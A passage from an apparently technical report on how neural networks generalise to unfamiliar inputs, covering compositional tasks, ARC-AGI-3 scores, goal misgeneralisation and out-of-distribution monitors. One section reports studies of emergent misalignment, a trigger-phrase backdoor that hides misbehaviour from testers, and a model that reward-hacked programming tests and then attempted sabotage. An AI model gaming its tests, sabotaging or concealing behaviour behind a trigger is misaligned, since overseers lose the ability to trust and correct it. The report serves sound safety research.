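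In tasks with more regularity, networks can generalize to unseen combinations in other ways. Chang and colleagues mention using general properties of an operation, such as the fact that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, and reusing the same operation at different steps. The SCAN commands also require another way to generalize, because "jump twice" and "walk twice" always have different outputs, so "jump" and "walk" are never functionally equivalent. A network that learns to treat the two words alike has to change the action in the output when the word in the input changes.

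### The amount of data for several steps

Chang and colleagues also worked out how much data a network needs if it relies only on swapping interchangeable parts. For the two-step task with n different symbols, the number of random examples needed to get all new combinations of familiar table entries right grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

For k = 2, the predicted exponent is 2.25 and the measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as many examples. For a task with three steps, the measured exponent was 2.58, so doubling the number of symbols requires about six times as many.

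These exponents stayed the same as the network grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and a different type of network, Mamba, gave a similar result on the two-step task. So if a network fails on new combinations because the data don't connect the parts often enough, a bigger network of the same kind is unlikely to help. With 50 symbols, accuracy on the two-step task jumped to nearly 100 percent at about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of all combinations of familiar table entries.

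For an engineer teaching a network that two parts are interchangeable, training examples that show both in several of the same contexts work better than examples that show each in different contexts. The "daxy" experiment instead used 1,000 copies of one context, and it failed.

The calculation is harder to apply to camera images. In a list of the obstacle classifier's scenes, asphalt and cobbles are interchangeable because the correct label for a deer is the same on either surface. If the data contain enough matching pairs of scenes, a deer in fog on unlit cobbles may be inside coverage. But coverage on the list shows only that the labels contain enough information, and the network may still be unable to find the deer in the pixels.

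### Variables that act through two paths

Swapping parts becomes much less useful when one variable affects the output in two ways. Suppose the question is how old a play's author was when writing it. The play determines both the author's year of birth and the year of writing. *Hamlet* and *Macbeth* have the same author but were written in different years, so they need different answers and are no longer interchangeable.

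In Chang and colleagues' version, the second symbol helped determine the intermediate symbol and was also a direct input to the final step. Two pairs of symbols must then have the same second symbol before the data can show that they are interchangeable. Each value of the second symbol therefore needs its own evidence, which leaves far fewer useful comparisons.

GPT-2 failed to master this task even when its training data contained almost every combination of familiar table entries. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did not do significantly better. Accuracy on new combinations finally reached 96 percent after 36,000 passes through the data. However, the network had formed a separate representation for each pairing of an intermediate symbol with a second input symbol, instead of one for each intermediate symbol. It was as if the network had learned about "Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet*"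 and "Shakespeare as the author of *Macbeth*" as two different people.

Writing out the steps helps with part of the problem. Chang and colleagues trained networks to output the intermediate symbol before the final one, a simple form of chain-of-thought. For the three-step task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required 3.4 times as many examples instead of six. The amount of data needed then grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps. In effect, the network had to learn several one-step tasks, each with a visible answer.

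For the variable with two paths, accuracy improved but remained imperfect under conditions in which the ordinary two-step task reached perfect accuracy. Even though the network had written down the intermediate symbol, its internal representations of that symbol still depended partly on the second input symbol. Writing down a step makes the result available, but the network may still process that result differently depending on where it came from.

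These networks learned to write one prescribed symbol per step, while current language models write their reasoning in ordinary language and choose the steps themselves. The experiments are therefore a reason to test language models on tasks where one fact matters twice, but they don't provide an estimate of how often those models fail.

### Compositional representations and unseen combinations

Looking inside a network might show whether it will handle new combinations correctly. If its internal representations consist of reusable parts, it seems reasonable to expect it to handle new combinations of those parts. The additive representations in the previous section supported this expectation for images, but adding up words is not enough for language, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

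Each word also needs a code for its role, such as subject or object. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for representations that multiply a code for each item by a code for its role and then add the results. Suppose the letters A, B and C have the codes 1, 2 and 3, the role "first" has the code (1, 0) and the role "second" has the code (0, 1). Then

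CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

The order now matters. We can also change the code for CA into (3, 2), the code for CB, by subtracting "A in second place" and adding "B in second place".

McCoy and colleagues fitted such formulas to networks that had learned their representations without any built-in roles. They replaced a network's own representation with the formula's result and checked whether the output stayed correct. For ten recurrent networks that reversed lists of letters, the best formula preserved the correct output in at least 99.98 percent of cases. They also tested GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. On each task, average accuracy with the formula was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

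Editing the representation also changed the output as expected. For example, when the researchers moved "polite" from "tourists" to a different noun inside the network, the output changed as if the input sentence had been changed that way. Across 31 types of edit, this worked 90 percent of the time on average. The model evidently uses these role-based parts to produce its output.

These findings seem to contradict the failures on SCAN and on chains of rules. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form compositional representations only for combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that uses a lookup table to store a list of numbers for each word. In a well-known example, the numbers for "king" minus those for "man" plus those for "woman" come close to those for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would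 not have adjusted its numbers, and the result would not match them.

The earlier experiments fit this explanation. In the SCAN network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For "jump", which appeared in the training data only on its own, the highest similarity to any other command was 0.15. Chang and colleagues found that inputs with the same intermediate symbol formed tight clusters inside the network when the data supported many swaps, while inputs outside coverage formed no clusters.

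In one test, McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula without any list that had, say, a C in third place, and it still predicted the network's representations of such lists. They withheld those lists only from the formula; the network itself had trained on lists of all kinds. The test therefore shows that the network's representations follow a regular pattern across familiar combinations, but it does not show how the network would represent a combination missing from its own training.

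Even for familiar inputs, the pattern is only approximate. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's representation of the final full stop. This network reconstructed 71 percent of the sentences exactly from the model's own representations and 96 percent from the cleaner versions that the formula produced. Small deviations from the pattern could add up over a long chain of steps, but nobody has shown that they cause the failures on new chains.

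An engineer who finds compositional structure inside a network therefore has a reason to expect some generalisation, but not enough to leave a combination of rules untested. These tests often take little work. Photographs of deer in fog are hard to get on demand, but a short program can write thousands of unfamiliar commands and work out the correct output for each. The chains of reasoning steps to withhold from training include the longest ones and those that depend on one variable twice.

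## Language models on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar contexts

Most of the networks in the last two sections learned one narrow task from data with deliberate gaps. Large language models learn from a large share of the text on the web, and developers then train them further on problems with checkable answers. Training data this broad might make the gaps unimportant. A carmaker may have no photograph of a deer on foggy, unlit cobbles, but people have written about deer, fog, cobbles and braking distances, so a language model's training text covers most of the relevant facts in many combinations.

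Some tasks will still be new, but a model that writes out its reasoning may be able to split them into steps it already knows. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested this with operations such as reversing or rotating a sequence. Models that had seen one of the operations only in single-step problems still used it accurately in nine-step problems if they wrote out the intermediate results, but their accuracy was poor if they didn't. If frontier models, the most capable ones, could do this with any task, engineers would no longer need to worry about missing combinations.

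### Games that nobody had seen

ARC-AGI-3 tests this argument directly with 135 small computer games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

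The designers tried to prevent players from scoring well without working out the rules. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it.

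The Foundation also keeps 110 of the games private, and they mostly use different mechanics from the 25 public ones. It made them different because of its experience with the previous versions, whose private puzzles resembled the public ones. While testing Google's Gemini 3, it noticed that the model's reasoning translated the digits 3 and 6 into green and magenta. The puzzles use these colours, but the prompt had not mentioned them, so the model had probably been trained on many such puzzles.

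The score depends on how many actions a model needs. If a fairly good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1 percent, for that level. In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent overall. In November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent, in a run that used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

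A "set-up", or harness, is the software that connects the model to the game. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at different reasoning levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
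| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model playing the same games, so an inability to work out the rules can't explain the gap. The model evidently had trouble rebuilding its earlier work from its notes. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent in an official run. According to The Decoder, the software in that run discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

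A test score therefore describes a model together with its software, and a company that changes the software needs to test again. Adding software doesn't always help. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One of them raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

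The result is still strong evidence that frontier models can handle unfamiliar tasks. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. It is harder to determine how far this extends beyond the games. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, and by the 3/n rule, 55 successes without a failure put the failure rate below about 5 percent for games from the same source. That limit doesn't apply to tasks from other sources. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

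Developers may also have trained their models on thousands of similar games since March. Keeping the test games private doesn't prevent this, and the Foundation believes that it happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier puzzles. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a model to play such games, but if the training produced much of the improvement, the score is weaker evidence of how the model would do on tasks for which nobody has built similar examples. Success on one test of novelty also doesn't guarantee success on the next. In ARC Prize's November table, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 81.7 percent on the previous version of the test and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

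### Skills that work alone and fail together

A model can also master two skills and fail when it has to use both. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found an extreme case in small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers left each model's weights unchanged and taught it a skill by training a "soft prompt", 20 lists of numbers placed before the input in place of words.

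One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits in pairs, turning that result into 66747328. Other skills edit a name or a total in a record. To combine two skills, the researchers either put both skills' blocks in front of the input and ran the model once, or ran the model with the first block and then ran it again on the output with the second block.

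Average accuracy was between 0.9 and 7.6 percent with a single run, depending on the model and the task, and between 88.2 and 100 percent with two runs. The digit skills in all 27 pairs interfered with each other in every model, even though the researchers supplied the right skills in the right order.

Training skills next to each other helped, but mainly for the exact blocks trained together. In two of the models, skills trained this way reached median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 percent. The researchers then replaced one block with another trained separately for the same operation. Each replacement was at least 90 percent accurate alone, but the accuracy of the combination fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent, so two blocks that do the same job were not interchangeable in the sense of the previous section.

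The study did not test any frontier models, and its soft prompts differ from the written instructions most people give a model. With the record-editing skills described in text, the largest model came within 10 points of its two-run accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs. The failure of soft prompts is therefore a reason to test combinations of skills in larger models, but it doesn't predict how often those models fail.

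*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on programming tasks made by joining existing ones, for example by finding an old version of a program that contained several known bugs in shared files. In another set of tasks, the model had to complete a computer-checked proof that a chain of functions works correctly. The last column of the table shows the expected result for three problems if each failed independently at the rate measured for single problems.

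| Task and model | One problem | Two | Three | Expected for three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug repair, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Bug repair, Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | 55% |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 83% |
| Proofs, Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Sol repaired every bug when it was the only one to fix, so its failures when there were several must come from the combination. Repairing one bug can disturb the code around another, and the model also had to work out how many bugs there were. In the proofs, what the model proves about one function has to be strong enough to justify the call to the next, a requirement that arises only when functions are combined. No model completed any of the 100 proofs with ten functions. The failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol that Fang and colleagues analysed had used all ten permitted rounds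 of corrections, so some might have succeeded with more rounds.

Language models can become less accurate when a prompt contains several problems, even if the problems are unrelated. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected science questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several of them into one prompt. With ten questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Smaller models' accuracy fell more, although nearly all the responses fitted within the length limit.

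The likely cause is that the models reasoned less about each question. In a typical case, with k questions in the prompt, the reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to k^(−0.54), so each of ten questions got about 29 percent of the reasoning it would have got alone. The models still answered easy questions correctly but often failed those that needed long reasoning. Each model failed much the same questions at different prompt sizes, with a correlation of 0.81, but the overlap between models was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.24. Engineers can therefore identify fragile tasks, but they have to repeat the work for each new model. The effect on Claude Opus 5 was also small in ordinary use, with a loss of less than one point on the whole question set at six questions per prompt.

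Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, reported much larger losses after adding logic to multiple-choice questions. If the correct answer is B, the new options might include "B or C is correct", "C is not correct" and "only A is correct", and the model has to select every true statement. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, lost between 31 and 56 percent. Some of this loss comes from the stricter scoring. A model that judges each statement correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all of four statements right 81 percent of the time.

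Grading mistakes can also exaggerate the problem. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could solve each step separately but not the whole problem in 33 to 48 percent of families of mathematics problems, depending on the model. Removing suspected checking or formatting errors reduced the range to 24 to 37 percent.

A model can also fail a long task when combining the parts adds no difficulty, because it has some chance of failing each part. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment of a long computer task 88 percent of the time. At that rate, it should pass six such segments in a row 46 percent of the time (0.88^6), and it actually did so 47 percent of the time. Testing the segments separately would have accurately predicted this result, but the same method would have greatly overestimated success on the *CodeWalk*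 tasks.

When a task can be divided, the software around a model, called a harness, can run the parts separately. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and sends each to a fresh run of a model. Every run receives a familiar kind of input, even if the document is far longer than any in training. After training only on short tasks, this harness handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without a harness improved less.

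The division can still be wrong. For example, one of the other harnesses learned to read fixed portions of the data, which worked on short documents but failed on long ones. Dividing the work also does little to help with requirements that span several parts, like those in the chained proofs.

### Skilled behaviour with the wrong aim

Even when a system handles an unfamiliar input skilfully, it can do something unacceptable. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities on new inputs but uses them to pursue a different goal from the intended one, because the same behaviour served both goals during training.

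*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, a network trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character still dodged the obstacles expertly but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The training data did not favour "get the coin" over "go right", just as the coloured digits did not discourage a network from using colour. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

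A test of how well the character avoids obstacles would not have revealed this failure. To detect failures of this kind, engineers need to think of a plausible substitute for the intended goal and then test cases in which the two goals lead to different actions.

Language models can also start to behave badly in contexts that seem unrelated to their latest training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o additional training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

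About 20 percent of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some recommended that AI enslave humans. The rate was about 6 percent on a broader set of questions, which better represents the overall effect. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

The questions were ordinary English conversation, the most familiar kind of input for a language model. An engineer who had tested GPT-4o on conversation before the fine-tuning might well have assumed that training it on 6,000 pieces of code wouldn't change those results. After fine-tuning, engineers need to repeat tests even on kinds of input that the new data didn't include.

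The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, although the code itself was the same. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when they included the phrase, and to fewer than one in 1,000 when they didn't. Testers who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

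Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared the internal activity of models before and after such training and found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening the pattern in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. On this account, training on secretly flawed code makes the model imitate the sort of character who would write it, and the model then imitates that character in other conversations too. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored acceptable behaviour.

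That remedy may work only in the contexts it covers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It then attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users in other tasks. After standard safety training with chat prompts, the model behaved acceptably in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better. It still cheated, but this led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere, in line with the security-class result.

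### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Some unacceptable behaviour is too rare to show up in a test of practical size. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that complies with a forbidden request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million random prompts would almost certainly miss this behaviour, but the model would comply about a hundred times over ten billion prompts in use. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 million prompts without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 100 million.

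Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each prompt. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so even a prompt that it almost always refuses has some small probability of producing a harmful reply. A pass or a failure hides this probability, but developers can measure it and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. The method has five steps:

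1. Draw a random sample of prompts, such as 1,000, and estimate for each the probability p that the reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a sample of 1,000, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Plot the logarithms of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line.
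5. Extend the line to one prompt in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability p of at least 10^−6 of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, a difference of 0.41. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds another 0.41, which multiplies the exponent of p by two thirds. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful reply about 1.7 percent of the time, even though the test probably produced no harmful replies.

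If the probability p of a harmful reply is 10^−6, measuring it by collecting replies would take millions of replies. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful text. This takes a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other way of wording a harmful reply.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests its method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their earlier versions without safety training. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time,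 compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a comparison that forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the second assumption can fail even when the first holds. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the ten highest scores come only from other kinds, and the forecast can be much too low. Random tests of the obstacle classifier had the same problem with people on crutches.

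This also happens with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from a sample of 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050.

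One approach is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, many prompts are repeatedly split into a small test set and a large set that represents actual use, and the model is trained so that the forecast from the test set matches the result on the large set. This cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, and typically by a factor of about 3 on toxic prompts. The large set still has to contain the rare kinds of prompt, so someone has to collect them.

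Other researchers estimate rare behaviour by making it more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collects its replies and corrects for the change. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of a reply. With 500 replies, this method can measure probabilities of around one in 10,000, while ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of replies. The method measures the risk of a given prompt, so it can't find dangerous prompts that nobody has thought of.

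*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model gives severe replies across a specified distribution of prompts. The method works even for commercial models whose internals are secret. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever the researchers could compare the two. They make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities, where direct sampling would take too many samples and developers most need an estimate.

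## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Engineers can leave a class of inputs out of training if a runtime monitor recognises its members and a fallback handles them. This only works if the monitor detects those inputs reliably.

Most monitors calculate a score from the input and the network's response to it, and reject the input if the score reaches a fixed threshold. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) describes this design, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

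### Density of the training data

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) gives an early version of the proposal, which Bishop had presented at a conference in 1993. Companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. According to Bishop, an important source of errors was new inputs that differ significantly from the training data. He studied how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the output.

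One example is a system that monitors pipelines carrying a mixture of oil, water and gas. Gamma rays pass through the pipe along several lines, and a network uses the measurements to estimate how much of each substance the pipe contains. According to *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks*, this is difficult because the three substances can form many different arrangements in the pipe. Some of those arrangements could easily be missing from the training data.

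A monitor of this kind estimates how densely the training examples are packed around a new measurement. One simple way is to place a small, smooth hill on each training example and add up the heights of the hills at the new measurement. If the total is close to zero, no training example is nearby, and the monitor marks the network's output as unreliable.

A low density of training examples around an input is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the output is wrong. A network that has learned a simple rule can be right far from its training examples, and a network can be wrong even where examples are dense if two kinds of input look alike there. Because the monitor measures only novelty, it can't establish whether the output is acceptable, which is what the engineers want to know.

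Estimating density by adding up hills works for a few measurements but not for the pixels of a photograph. If a deer moves one step to the left, a large share of the pixel values change, so almost every new photograph is far from all the old ones. Modern methods therefore use the network's output, its internal features, or a second network that learns the density.

### Output confidence and distance between features

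The simplest modern score is the network's confidence. A classifier calculates a number for each label and converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the obstacle classifier receives an image of a kangaroo and calculates 6 for "deer", 3 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight labels. The standard conversion raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives "deer" a confidence of 93 percent. A monitor that rejects everything below 80 percent would accept the kangaroo image.

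The percentages only compare the ten labels with each other, and none of the labels means "something else". Lust and Condurache also note that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Low confidence is a good reason to distrust an output, but a network can also be highly confident about an unfamiliar input.

Distance-based scores use the list of numbers that the network calculates just before its final layer. The monitor stores the average list for each label in the training data and measures how far a new input is from the nearest average. This is usually the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the training examples vary little in that direction. Another method measures the distance to the nearest individual training examples.

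Both methods depend on what the network has learned to represent. If training never required the network to distinguish kangaroos from deer, its internal features for the two may be almost identical, in which case no measure of distance between those features will separate them.

### Density models that prefer foreign images

A second neural network can learn the density of the training images directly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that, for several pairs of data sets, such networks gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Many researchers had expected a lower density, because these networks had become good at generating realistic pictures.

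Researchers trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs of animals and vehicles used in earlier experiments. They then measured how many bits per colour value the model would need to encode an image. Fewer bits mean the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

| Images | Bits per colour value |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.46 |
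| Photographs of house numbers | 2.39 |

The model was not trained on house numbers, yet it assigned much higher densities to these photographs than to its own training images. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average difference from the new CIFAR-10 images is about 3,300 bits, a density ratio of roughly 10^994. A monitor that rejected low-density images would have rejected the animals and vehicles first. Two other kinds of density model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to the animals and vehicles.

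*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) links the problem to image simplicity. Simple images got the highest likelihoods, whatever they showed. In a smooth image, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, and many photographs of house numbers are smoother than a photograph of a dog on grass.

The single most likely outcome can also be very atypical. If a coin lands on heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because each toss is more likely to land on heads than tails. But nearly every real sequence contains about 60 heads, and 100 heads would be good evidence of a different coin. A high density therefore doesn't show that an image resembles the training data. Correcting the density for the image's simplicity made these models useful detectors, according to the 2019 paper.

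### Current benchmark results

Researchers usually test detectors with a network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They mix new images from these categories with images of other things, and measure how often the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports results for 18 detectors. Its "far" images, such as close-ups of textures, differ a lot from the training categories, while its "near" images show things that resemble those categories. The table gives the results of five detectors on a transformer and a convolutional network.

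| Score | Transformer, near | Transformer, far | Convolutional, near | Convolutional, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output confidence | 73.5% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 73.9% | 90.7% | 68.6% | 90.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.0% | 92.7% | 55.4% | 74.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, features scaled to equal length | 79.9% | 93.3% | 74.7% | 95.1% |
| ASH, which trims the network's internal activity first | 53.2% | 51.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

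Every detector did better on far images than on near ones, except ASH on the transformer. Shin and Kim explain that far images mostly fail to activate the features typical of the label the network chooses, while near images activate them much as real members of that category do. They propose an additional score that measures whether these features occur in the usual proportions for that label. It improved detection of near images in all 126 combinations of detector and network they tried, typically by a few percentage points.

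ASH has the best results in the table on the convolutional network but performs close to chance on the transformer. Engineers who replace the network therefore have to retest the monitor, even if the monitor's code stays the same.

Detectors that compare images with text show a similar gap. They measure whether an image fits the names of the familiar categories better than a long list of other words. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports scores of 84.2 percent on a set of unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones and 96.7 percent on textures. The score was 100 percent when the familiar images were CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits, but that doesn't mean the detector can distinguish similar categories, such as kangaroos and deer.

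Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They started with 2,597 ImageNet photographs that earlier reviewers had been unable to assign to any of the 1,000 categories. They concluded that 655 showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that the original data set had labelled "electric ray", and that 962 did belong to one of the categories. Trained annotators with image search and AI tools couldn't determine whether the remaining 980, over a third of the photographs, belonged to any of them.

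Rozumnyi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5 percent of familiar images. The best of the 21 detectors for ordinary classifiers accepted 64.4 percent of the 655 unfamiliar images. No detector, including those that compare images with text, accepted fewer than 51 percent. These unfamiliar images are an extreme sample, because they had already misled the people who built ImageNet. But the unfamiliar inputs that are most dangerous in practice may also resemble familiar ones.

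Results on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on networks that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had no labelled examples of unfamiliar materials had a median result within one percentage point of guessing.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

The benchmarks mostly use objects that are missing from the training data. Novel combinations are harder to catch because each part is familiar. Suppose a car has a thermometer and a sensor for ice on the road, and its training data contain cold, icy roads and hot, dry roads. A hailstorm then covers a hot street with ice. The temperature and the amount of ice are each within the range of the training data, so a monitor that checks each reading against its own limits will accept the input. A check against an operational design domain that lists the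 two ranges separately will also accept it.

A joint check can flag it. Suppose temperature and ice have a correlation of −0.9 in the training data, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. For two readings x and y with correlation r, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

A cold, icy road at (−1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5. A hot, icy road at (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 6.7, although each reading is as far from its average as on the cold road. A threshold of 4 would separate the two.

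Adding up separate scores for each part is not enough, as Zhou and Xiang (2026) show in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*. Suppose the monitor gives each temperature and each road condition its own novelty score and adds the two. Then

hot-and-icy + cold-and-dry = cold-and-icy + hot-and-dry

because both sides contain the same four scores. If the two familiar combinations on the right are below the threshold, the two on the left can't both be above it. The monitor might flag hot, icy roads by treating heat and ice as slightly suspicious in themselves, but it would then accept cold, dry ones. If the engineers don't know which of the missing combinations is dangerous, they can't rely on such a score.

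Zhou and Xiang used this fact to design a fair test. They took two images with correct captions and swapped the captions, choosing images for which both swapped captions were wrong. A detector passes if it gives the original pairing a higher total score than the swapped one. Any detector that scores images and captions separately gets exactly 50 percent, however good it is at spotting odd images or odd sentences.

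CLIP, which matches images with captions, distinguished right captions from wrong ones well when the wrong caption mentioned an object missing from the image. When both objects were present and the wrong caption reversed which was on the left, its accuracy was close to chance. When the wrong caption reversed which object was larger, it got 76 percent right. A small classifier trained on CLIP's features did slightly better on size but was still close to chance on left and right. A joint check can only use information the features contain, and CLIP's features seem to retain very little about which object is on which side.

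Another approach is to record which objects occur together. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) splits the network's features into several parts, labels each part separately, and compares the resulting set of labels with the sets found in the training data. In one example, a dog and a shark appear together in the sea, and the network has been trained to recognize dogs but not sharks. An ordinary classifier labels the scene with 52.9 percent confidence because it relies mainly on the dog. Combining the predictions for the separate parts lowers the confidence to 20.8 percent.

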